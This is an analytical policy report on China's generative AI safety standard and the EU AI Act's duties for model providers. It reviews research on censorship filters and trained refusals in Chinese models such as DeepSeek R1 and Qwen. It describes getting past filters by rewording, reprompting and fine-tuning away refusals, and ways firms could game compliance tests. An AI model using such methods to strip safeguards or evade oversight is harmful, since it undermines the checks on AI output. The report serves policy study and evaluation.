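| Training data | Exclude any source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content; filter all data before training | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items pass a manual check; at least 98% pass an automated check of a tenth or more of the data |
| Safety fine-tuning | Treat safety as a main measure of quality in training; at least 90% of the model's output free of the 31 risks; refuse extreme questions and answer the rest | At least 1,000 questions for each check of output; at least 95% refusal of questions to refuse, at most 5% of questions to answer |
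| System prompt | None | None |
| Input and output filters | Check what users type; on devices, check output as well | A list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly; a review of documents and mechanisms |
| Access controls | Suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material; keep minors out of unsuitable services | Check that the rules are public and the controls exist |

A data source can be a website's domain, a supplier or an open dataset. The firm samples each source before and after collecting from it, then filters the data it keeps. Data that barely passes the manual check can still contain one bad item in 25. This filtering is much less strict than Rathi and Radford's, which left a model ignorant of medicine, so it probably would not keep a model from learning a subject. Many firms would also remove pornography and violent text without any legal duty, so the political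 categories on a filter's list are better evidence of the law's effect than the filter's existence.

The standard gives two examples of suitable measures for training. A firm can test the model on risky questions, improve it and test it again, or fine-tune it on data that annotators have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each safety label.

To test refusals, the appendix calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The questions to answer must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A keyword list that blocked every mention of a sensitive subject would therefore fail. The model, or a classifier in front of it, has to separate acceptable from unacceptable questions on the same subject. For a specialised model,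 the questions to answer can omit topics unrelated to its field, but the model must then refuse questions on those topics.

Endangering someone's health is among the 31 risks, so a harmful answer to the question about a dangerous dose of a sedative would count against the model's 90 per cent requirement. But the bank of questions to refuse only has to cover the groups of risks on socialist values and discrimination, so it need not include the sedative question. A firm offering a medical service must also design its own protection, suited to the service's level of risk.

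For hosted services, the standard requires firms to check users' input and have staff monitor the service. It does not expressly require an output filter, though the duty to stop illegal content gives firms a strong reason to have one. The suggested keyword list of 10,000 entries must include at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the firm decides what most of the list covers.

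The standard does require an output check on phones and other devices that run the model locally. The user must activate the service through an official channel. A security module on the device then reviews the model's output using a keyword library or similar technology and keeps safety logs, which it must be able to upload or export. When the device goes online, it receives new keywords, security settings and patches. After a major update, users who have not updated the model for a long time get repeated reminders.

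These duties depend on a company still controlling the software around the model, as a phone maker usually does. Phone makers have little commercial reason to install a political keyword list on every handset, so the law is more likely to be the cause of that measure than of the removal of pornography from training data.

### What the 90 per cent test measures

The standard defines model-generated content as original content "directly output by the model" without further processing. An output filter should therefore not help a model reach the 90 per cent pass mark. If a model gives unsafe answers to 200 of 1,000 test questions and a filter blocks 190 of them, users would see only ten unsafe answers, but the model would still score 80 per cent and fail.

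The test method in GB/T 45654 is less precise than this definition. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank and has people judge the output, then draws at least 1,000 for a check with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. The score must reach 90 per cent both times. The method refers to "model-generated content", so the definition should apply, but it does not require the tester to switch off the filters or query the model directly. For copyright, by contrast, the tester enters the questions through the service's own interface. This difference in wording supports the view that the 90 per cent applies to the model without filters. But a firm could put the questions through its finished app and report the filtered score, and no step in the procedure would reveal this.

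The definition also counts answers shaped by a system prompt as direct output, because the prompt changes what the model writes instead of filtering an existing answer. A firm could plausibly raise its score by adding a few paragraphs of instructions, without new training. The method does not specify which system prompt, if any, the tester should use. It is also unclear on refusals, because it measures the model's refusal rate without excluding standard replies that a filter supplies.

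The firm may also have a good deal of influence over the questions. The suggested bank holds at least 2,000, but the minimums for each risk total only 1,130, and the firm can choose the subjects of the rest. The text does not require the questions used to test the model to be kept separate from those used to improve it. Chance also matters near the pass mark, since a score based on 1,000 questions can easily be two percentage points too high or too low. An authority that used its own unpublished questions would get a more reliable result.

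Even under a strict version of the test, filters would still have unsafe answers to catch, because a model can pass while answering one in ten risky questions unsafely. The Interim Measures make the firm responsible for the output as the producer of online content, so it has good reason to train the model well enough to pass and then filter out many of the remaining unsafe answers. The pass mark limits how much a firm can save on training the model by relying on filters.

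### How the 2024 version differed

Most of the figures first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The document already included the 5 per cent limit on sources, the pass rates for data and output, and the definition of unprocessed output.

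The standard also required any firm that built its service on another company's foundation model to use one already on file with the authorities. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary from the time of the standard's release, warned that enforcement would hurt Chinese start-ups using Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. It saw the rule as a possible sign that the government wanted China to have its own models.

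GB/T 45654 omits this rule, but some of its effect probably remains, because only an app that calls a filed model can use the registration route. A firm that builds a public chatbot on an unfiled model would normally have to file the service itself, and would struggle to produce records for training data it never saw.

The older document let a firm depart from a requirement if it explained how another measure achieved the same safety effect and provided proof. The 2025 standard has no such clause, although its test methods are only for reference. It does let firms choose how many illegal or unhealthy inputs lead to a user's suspension, whereas the older document set the limit at three in a row or five in a day.

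TC260 had also told firms to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard drops that passage, and its list of 31 risks does not mention such weapons. The filtering duty is therefore not aimed at biological and chemical weapons, the subjects that pretraining filtering seems to suit best.

### How much force the standard has

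The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a firm does not break the law simply by departing from it. Both appendices, which include the test figures and the list of 31 risks, are for reference only, even though the 90 per cent figure in the main text depends on that list. In the 2024 document, the list of risks was binding, and the pass rates for data and output were in the main body.

The standard is meant to support filing, registration and testing. Its practical force comes from the filing process, because a firm that needs approval has good reason to follow the most detailed official guide available. Geopolitechs similarly described the 2024 document as having no legal force but still being used by regulators to assess services. Under that document, a firm could do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it did its own, the firm's legal representative, the person in charge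 of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part all had to sign the report.

In the note to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET questions whether China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The standard calls for firms to repeat their internal safety assessment after important updates, but each firm has to judge which updates are important.

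In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. These totals show that regulators police apps and content, but not whether anyone checks a model's unfiltered output or samples its training data. Measurements of what services such as DeepSeek's block are better evidence of how the models behave.

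Firms that the standard affects helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. Their involvement probably made the requirements workable, but it also means some of its numerical requirements may match what large companies were already doing. For those companies, the standard may have added more paperwork than safety work, while a smaller firm without its own annotators and question banks would have had to change more.

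### Publishing weights without running a service

The Interim Measures appear to place no duties on someone who only publishes a model's weights. They apply to services that generate content for the public, and weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. The standard similarly defines the responsible party as one that offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A download doesn't fit this definition well, though a regulator could argue that the "etc." covers it.

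Other rules might still apply to a publisher of model weights. Provisions on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, voices and similar content) have been in force since January 2023. According to Xie and colleagues, they require both services and some technical supporters to file their algorithms. It is unclear whether releasing weights counts as technical support. The ethics review measures could also cover a publisher in China, because they apply to research and development before any release.

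A company such as DeepSeek, which publishes weights and also runs a public chatbot, has the full set of duties for the chatbot. If it releases the same model that it prepared for filing, people who download the weights get whatever safety work went into the data and fine-tuning, but not the filters. The company can release a different version instead.

Anyone who hosts a downloaded model for the Chinese public takes on the duties for that service. The host can test the output, fine-tune the model and add filters, but it cannot sample data sources or clean a dataset that another company has already used for training. To meet those requirements, it needs the publisher's records or a model that the authorities already have on file.

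## DeepSeek and other Chinese models on different hosts

Neither a company that runs DeepSeek's weights for customers outside China nor a person who runs them on a private machine has the duties that DeepSeek has for its own chatbot. The same model can therefore run under the Chinese content rules on one host and outside them on another, which creates a natural experiment, though an imperfect one. Restrictions in the weights remain when the model moves to a new host, while those in the filters or the system prompt disappear.

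Political questions make a better test here than questions about drug doses. Chinese and American firms both have reasons to refuse to say what dose of a drug is lethal, but a firm gains nothing commercially by refusing to name China's president.

DeepSeek can filter requests to its own app, website and API because they pass through its servers, but it cannot filter requests to its models when they run on a foreign host, such as Microsoft's Azure cloud, or on a private machine.

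Journalists noticed the filters outside the model in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. When Fortune (2025) asked the app about the history of Tiananmen Square, it began to display an account of the 1989 massacre, then replaced the text with an apology that the subject was beyond its scope. The model had evidently written the answer and something outside it had removed it. Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025) also found the China-hosted version less likely to give answers that might offend the Chinese government.

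### What the Chinese services block

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for filters that work separately from the model. They tested the web versions of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba). With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every question into each service five times, each time in a new chat with web search on.

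The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server to compare what the server sent with what the user saw. When they asked Qwen who leads China, for example, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing only a content warning.

The table counts a question as blocked if a filter stopped it in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | All versions (of 240) |
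|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Five firms subject to the same rules blocked between 6 and 78 per cent of the same questions. The rules evidently give firms a lot of room to decide how much to filter, or how much to leave to other layers.

The input filters for DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen stopped the same questions in all five runs, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Every question they stopped contained a word or combination of words that set off the filter by itself, which suggests that the filters use keyword lists like those in the national standard.

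Output filters were much less predictable. Counting each service separately, they blocked 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those in all five runs. An output filter reads the model's text, which varies from run to run, so a forbidden name may appear in one answer and not in the next. Of the questions DeepSeek did not block at the input, it answered 88 per cent when it skipped the web search and only 22 per cent when it completed one. Search results may have put more forbidden detail into the answers, or DeepSeek may have searched more often when the question was sensitive.

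Many of these blocks came late. At DeepSeek and Qwen, the text that reached the browser before a block was on average almost as long as a normal answer. In these cases the model had written most of an answer instead of refusing, so the filter blocked text that fine-tuning had not prevented.

### Why trained refusals may not satisfy a strict duty

The Chinese government can hold companies liable for illegal content whether or not they knew it was illegal, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. Ablove and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone cannot meet a duty this strict. Because a model's output is partly random, it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, and users know many ways to get around refusals. Cleaning the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because the datasets are too large to clean completely and a model can generate objectionable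 claims that were never in them.

In the researchers' own data, questions that drew a trained refusal did so in only three out of five runs on average. When they asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, one of five answers called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four cited the dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair.

This evidence is thin, and the researchers themselves call it anecdotal. Their list of trained refusals contains 57 answers from about 6,000 conversations. It leaves out every question that an input filter stopped, because those questions never reached the model.

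Filters are not reliable either. Ablove and colleagues got past every input and output filter with simple rewording. But a keyword filter fails mainly when someone tries to evade it, while a trained refusal can fail by chance on an ordinary question. A firm can also add a name to a keyword list the day the name becomes sensitive, without retraining the model. A firm that is liable for each answer therefore has good reason to add filters, even if it has trained the model carefully.

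### What stays in the weights

The released version of R1 still censors its answers without DeepSeek's filters. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after removing any that other companies' models treated as harmful. In about 97 per cent of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and, rather than refuse, gave a stock statement favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

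The researchers chose the 10,030 prompts because R1 censored them, so the number doesn't show how often R1 censors in general. A more informative test used 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. On 86 of those topics, R1 censored more than 90 per cent of the questions. When Naseh and colleagues translated the original prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, but 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

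In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API, where both training and filters could affect the answer. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, then compared its written reasoning with its final answer. Twelve prompts got no answer; four of these produced an API error warning of risky content, and eight came back blank. In another 72 cases, the reasoning contained key terms from the prompt but the answer contained none of them. None of the 20 unrelated control topics, such as the Maui wildfires, produced either result.

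The error messages must come from a filter. The cause of the 72 missing subjects is harder to identify, because R1's training could have taught it to change the subject, or DeepSeek could have intervened between the reasoning and the answer. To see what an unaltered answer might look like, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. But V3 has its own restrictions, so its answers are a poor guide to what an uncensored model would have written.

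The audit makes R1 look much more open than *R1dacted* does. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Naseh and colleagues tested smaller models derived from R1, which might have had stricter moderation. But Naseh's team ran its main tests on the full R1 and found almost no censorship in the smaller models. The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation. The audit invited comments on a "social issue" and included many topics in public health, business and education. It also counted an answer as censored only if every key term was missing, so an evasive answer that repeated the topic's name would count as uncensored.

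Tests of newer models have also found restrictions in the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. An earlier CAISI evaluation, using a smaller set of questions, found that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that these weights run locally, so the pattern seems to come from the model rather than an external filter. CAISI is not neutral. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*,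 the US commerce secretary uses the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But academic researchers without that interest have found the same kind of behaviour.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by changing only the place named in a political request. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This pattern closely matches earlier findings on Chinese social media censorship, and general caution would not produce it. The gap between China and other places also appeared in open-weight models, but Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot separate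 the effect of the weights from that of the software that serves the model.

### Filters that follow the API

Some Chinese providers also filter requests from developers abroad. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) sent 200 prompts containing claims critical of China to nineteen models. Moonshot's API rejected 55 of the 200 prompts sent to Kimi K3 before the model could answer, and no other provider in the test did so. Kimi K3 complied with China-critical requests 64 percentage points less often than with harmless political ones. The rejected prompts can explain at most 27.5 points of that gap, so the model itself must have declined many of the rest.

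Using a foreign intermediary does not necessarily remove a filter of this kind. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) accessed Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and some sensitive prompts still returned errors. OpenRouter probably forwarded the requests to servers with a filter in front of the model. To avoid the filter, a developer has to change who runs the model, which is possible only if the provider has released the weights.

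### Whether data filtering had an effect

Most of the evidence suggests that the models know about the forbidden subjects, so pretraining filtering probably did not remove them. Naseh and colleagues changed how they prompted R1 and obtained full answers to almost 98 per cent of the prompts it had censored. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of the paper's politically sensitive questions in English, but refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese.

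Studies of the models' internal workings also suggest that fine-tuning is responsible. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base version of Qwen2.5 with the version that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the fine-tuned version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but this does not show which stage of training produced it.

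Both Qwen versions learned from the same pretraining data, so comparing them cannot reveal what Alibaba left out of it. A filter could have removed some of the material on a subject, and a model might then know the main facts about Tiananmen but little about a local protest. Showing this would require the dataset itself or a second model trained on unfiltered data.

Some evidence suggests that regulators do influence the data. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the Cyberspace Administration of China's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign. According to the regulator, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web text, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the systems that recognise and block political and pornographic content. The regulator has an interest in reporting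 success, and the report does not show that BaiChuan's models have less knowledge as a result. But it suggests that one campaign can push different firms to work at different layers.

### What other companies can change

The trained restrictions remain when a foreign company hosts the model, though perhaps in weaker form. Naseh and colleagues sent the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored to DeepSeek-V3 on Azure, and about 13 per cent produced a similar stock answer or refusal. This shows that political restrictions can persist on an American company's servers, where no Chinese rule requires them, but it is not a clean comparison between hosts because V3 and R1 are different models.

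A downstream developer can reverse this training. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 and released the result as R1 1776, which showed none of the censorship patterns on the 10,030 prompts. But when two AI judges compared its answers with those that Naseh and colleagues had obtained from the original R1, one rated the original's answers more accurate in 58 per cent of cases and the other in 62.5 per cent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) therefore describes R1's censorship as neither a thin mask over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it.

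Restrictions can also disappear without anyone trying to remove them. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small models, and none censored more than 0.3 per cent of the prompts that R1 had censored. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar result from the American company CTGT, which trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not inherit the original's political restrictions. CTGT studied only one pair of models, and it sells customised models, though it says those don't use Chinese ones.

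Distillation does not always have this effect. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science changed little. The effect probably depends on whether the training examples contain political answers, which a developer interested in mathematics or finance has little reason to include.

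### How much of this the law explains

DeepSeek cannot run a filter on somebody else's computer, so its own filters would be missing there under any law. Better evidence of the law's influence is that companies free to add a political filter don't seem to want one. Azure's copy of V3 answered about 87 per cent of the prompts that R1 had censored, and Perplexity removed existing restrictions. A foreign host would have reason to offer a chatbot that avoids Chinese politics if customers wanted one.

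However, the filters also apply to users outside the law's scope. Before their main study, Ablove and colleagues tried the five services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and the input filters worked the same way in all three, although the Interim Measures cover only services for the mainland public. A single worldwide version may be cheaper to run, or the companies may fear trouble at home over what their chatbots tell foreigners. The researchers did not test from inside mainland China, so they could not tell whether users there face stricter filters. Such a difference would be much stronger evidence of the law's effect.

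The best evidence for the trained restrictions comes from Pan and Xu, who asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that cultural differences or weaker technology do not fully explain it, since those should affect answers on many subjects.

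ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The law could explain the difference, but so could ChatGLM's academic origins. Pan and Xu therefore say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They also cite reports that the regulator's audits focused on models' responses to political questions. Together with the national standard's pass mark for unfiltered output, such audits give firms a reason to train the model as well as filter its output.

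Training data is a partial alternative explanation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's line when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English, though no Chinese rule required their makers to arrange that. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment research is producing tools for censors, attributes this kind of behaviour to the Chinese government's heavy influence on the available Chinese text. The same influence could explain some of the difference between languages in Chinese models. It cannot explain most of their refusals, because Pan and Xu found a much larger gap between Chinese and foreign models than between languages within a model.

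A Chinese model could also pick up political answers from another company's model if its developer trained it on that model's outputs. The Taiwan experiment shows that a few dozen examples might be enough. The law would then have influenced the other company, and the developer would have copied the result, perhaps without noticing. The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are nearly uncensored, which suggests that this transfer is not automatic, but nobody outside these companies knows what is in their training data.

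A low number of blocks is weak evidence that the law had little effect on a firm. Doubao's filters stopped only 14 of the 240 questions, and Ablove and colleagues counted only 11 trained refusals. Their count did not include evasive answers or ones that repeated the official position. Stock statements made up most of R1's censorship, so Doubao could be far more restrictive than its 14 blocks suggest. It could also be more open than its competitors.

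The trained restrictions also affect people the Chinese rules don't cover. Since publishing weights alone seems to fall outside the Interim Measures, DeepSeek could probably have released a version of R1 without political fine-tuning. It may have found one version cheaper to maintain, or thought an uncensored release too risky for a company based in China. The law plausibly explains why DeepSeek trained its chatbot's model this way, but the company seems to have made its own choice to keep the restrictions in the weights it released.

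DeepSeek's own models also differed under the same rules. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, yet V3 censored only about 13 per cent of the prompts that R1 censored. Some of that gap arises because the prompts were chosen for R1's failure to answer them, which would make any other model look more open. Any remaining gap must come from how DeepSeek trained the two models, because the Interim Measures applied equally to both.

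## The EU AI Act's separate duties for model providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets separate duties for the company that releases a general-purpose model, the company that turns a model into a product, and the organisation that uses the product, whereas China's rules start with the service that reaches the public and work back to the model inside it. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. By December 2026 the duties on model providers applied, but most duties on high-risk products and the organisations using them were at least a year away.

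### Who has to do what

The Act distinguishes a model from an "AI system", which is roughly the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. A "provider" is a firm that puts either one on the market under its own name, so a downstream developer that sells a medical chatbot is usually also a provider, but of a system rather than a model. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital that runs the chatbot is therefore a deployer, but patients who use it for personal purposes are not.

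| Role under the Act | Example | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model (Article 53) | A firm that trains a language model | Keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | August 2025 |
| Provider of such a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | A firm with one of the most capable models | All of the above; also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025 |
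| Provider of a high-risk AI system | A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants | Show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements; monitor it afterwards | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system (Article 26) | A hospital that uses the ranking software | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, check data quality, monitor it, suspend it if a risk appears | Same dates |

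The duties in Article 53 do not cover what a model will answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the documentation duties as transparency measures. A provider could release a model that tells anyone the lethal dose of a sedative and still comply with Article 53, as long as its documents met the requirements. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that can only transcribe speech does not count.

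Article 55 contains the Act's requirement that model providers make their models safer. They must test the model adversarially and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to highly capable models and can cause harm at scale, for example to public health or security. Helping someone build a biological weapon fits this definition well, but stating the dangerous dose of a common sedative probably does not, because much weaker models can supply the same figure.

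The Act may still require the provider to report a death that results from the dose question, even if it did not require the provider to prevent it. A death caused by a systemic-risk model's answer, even indirectly, is a serious incident, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives the provider ten days to make an initial report.

High-risk systems include software that scores exams, ranks job applicants or decides who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk, and their providers mainly have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

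Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions for use, under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties on human oversight, data quality, monitoring and suspending use. A hospital can do all of this without access to the model, but its legal duties depend partly on the provider's instructions. If those instructions require an output filter to stay on, switching it off could breach Article 26.

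### How a firm changes role

A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants would probably become a provider in the third way. It would then have to show that the system meets requirements that lawmakers wrote mainly for software companies.

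The chatbot's original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the hospital comply by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the hospital targeted access for testing. It does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Providers have another reason to exclude high-risk uses in their documents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider markets it for broad use without excluding high-risk purposes. A company selling a general chatbot can therefore use a single restriction to avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. A hospital that ignores the restriction takes on a provider's duties and loses the right to the company's help.

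Article 25 partly makes up for this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. This requirement still applies when the restriction cancels the duty to help. However, the Act leaves the two firms to negotiate the details, and a small software company has little leverage over a leading model provider. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template contract terms, but they would be voluntary.

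CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the middle of the chain into firms that fine-tune models and firms that integrate them into products. A medical chatbot might combine one company's model, fine-tuned by another, with a third company's filter, which makes it harder to work out who should have known about a fault.

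A firm's role can also depend on where its product is sold. If a model provider outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, and a developer builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the Commission considers the developer to be the model's provider. The developer would then have to document training it never saw and summarise data it may be unable to obtain. A Chinese firm that files a service built on someone else's model weights has much the same problem.

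### What model providers must tell their customers

Article 53 requires model providers to give documentation to firms that intend to build on their models, even if the intended use is not high-risk. The documentation is meant to let those firms understand what the model can do, where it fails, and how to meet their own duties. Since August 2026, these firms have had a dedicated channel for complaining to the AI Office if a model provider does not meet its obligations, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

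Better information will probably lead these firms to do more safety work at the layers they control. A developer that learns that a model gives dosing advice when a question is phrased as fiction cannot clean the training data, but it can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt. The documentation duty narrows the knowledge gap that Reed and colleagues described, but it does not require the model provider to fix the fault.

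### The one-third threshold

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

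Suppose the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold for presuming systemic risk. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A fine-tune that takes 10²¹ operations uses 0.002 per cent as many as the original training, and would have to be nearly 17,000 times larger to reach the one-third threshold.

Removing a model's refusals can take far less than 10²¹ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, so 10²¹ operations would train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens. Naseh and colleagues needed only about a thousand training examples to change a model's answers about Taiwan. At 1,000 tokens per example, training the 100-billion-parameter model once on a set of that size would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the original training.

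The Commission's reasoning works better for new abilities than for lost safeguards. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so a very large modification has probably taught the model something. Removing refusals doesn't require teaching the model anything, because the dangerous knowledge is already there. A small fine-tune could therefore significantly change a model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test, while using far less compute than the threshold meant to indicate such a change.

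The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could argue that someone who used little compute to remove a leading model's refusals about weapons had become its provider, but its guidelines offer little support for this. They expressly allow exceptions in both directions to the criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, but contain no similar passage about modifiers. The Commission also acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion for modifiers, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

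If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the computing power used to train the original model, it must use a different threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example above, a developer without this information would reach the threshold with a fifth of the computing power it would otherwise need. The small fine-tune would still use less than 1/3,000 of the threshold.

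A developer that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model using more than a third of the original model's training compute has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the developer must also meet the Article 55 duties and notify the Commission. Because these duties all begin at the threshold, developers have a reason to keep large modifications just below it.

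Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, points out that the computing-power test does not apply to the original provider. This matters when a provider sells fine-tuning through its API, because the weights usually stay on the provider's servers, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. If a customer uses the service to weaken the model's refusals, the provider may be responsible for the result however little computing power it took.

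Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights at home may fall below the threshold and so have no duties as a model provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including cheap attempts to remove its safeguards. The Act therefore relies on the original provider to make those safeguards difficult to remove.

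### What Measure 5.1 requires

Model providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Measure 5.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires companies that sign to use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release and distribute the model.

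The measure lists examples without ranking them, including data filtering, fine-tuning, input and output filters, and staged access, which can mean limiting the API to vetted users or holding back the weights at first. A company can also offer other firms tools for reducing the risk.

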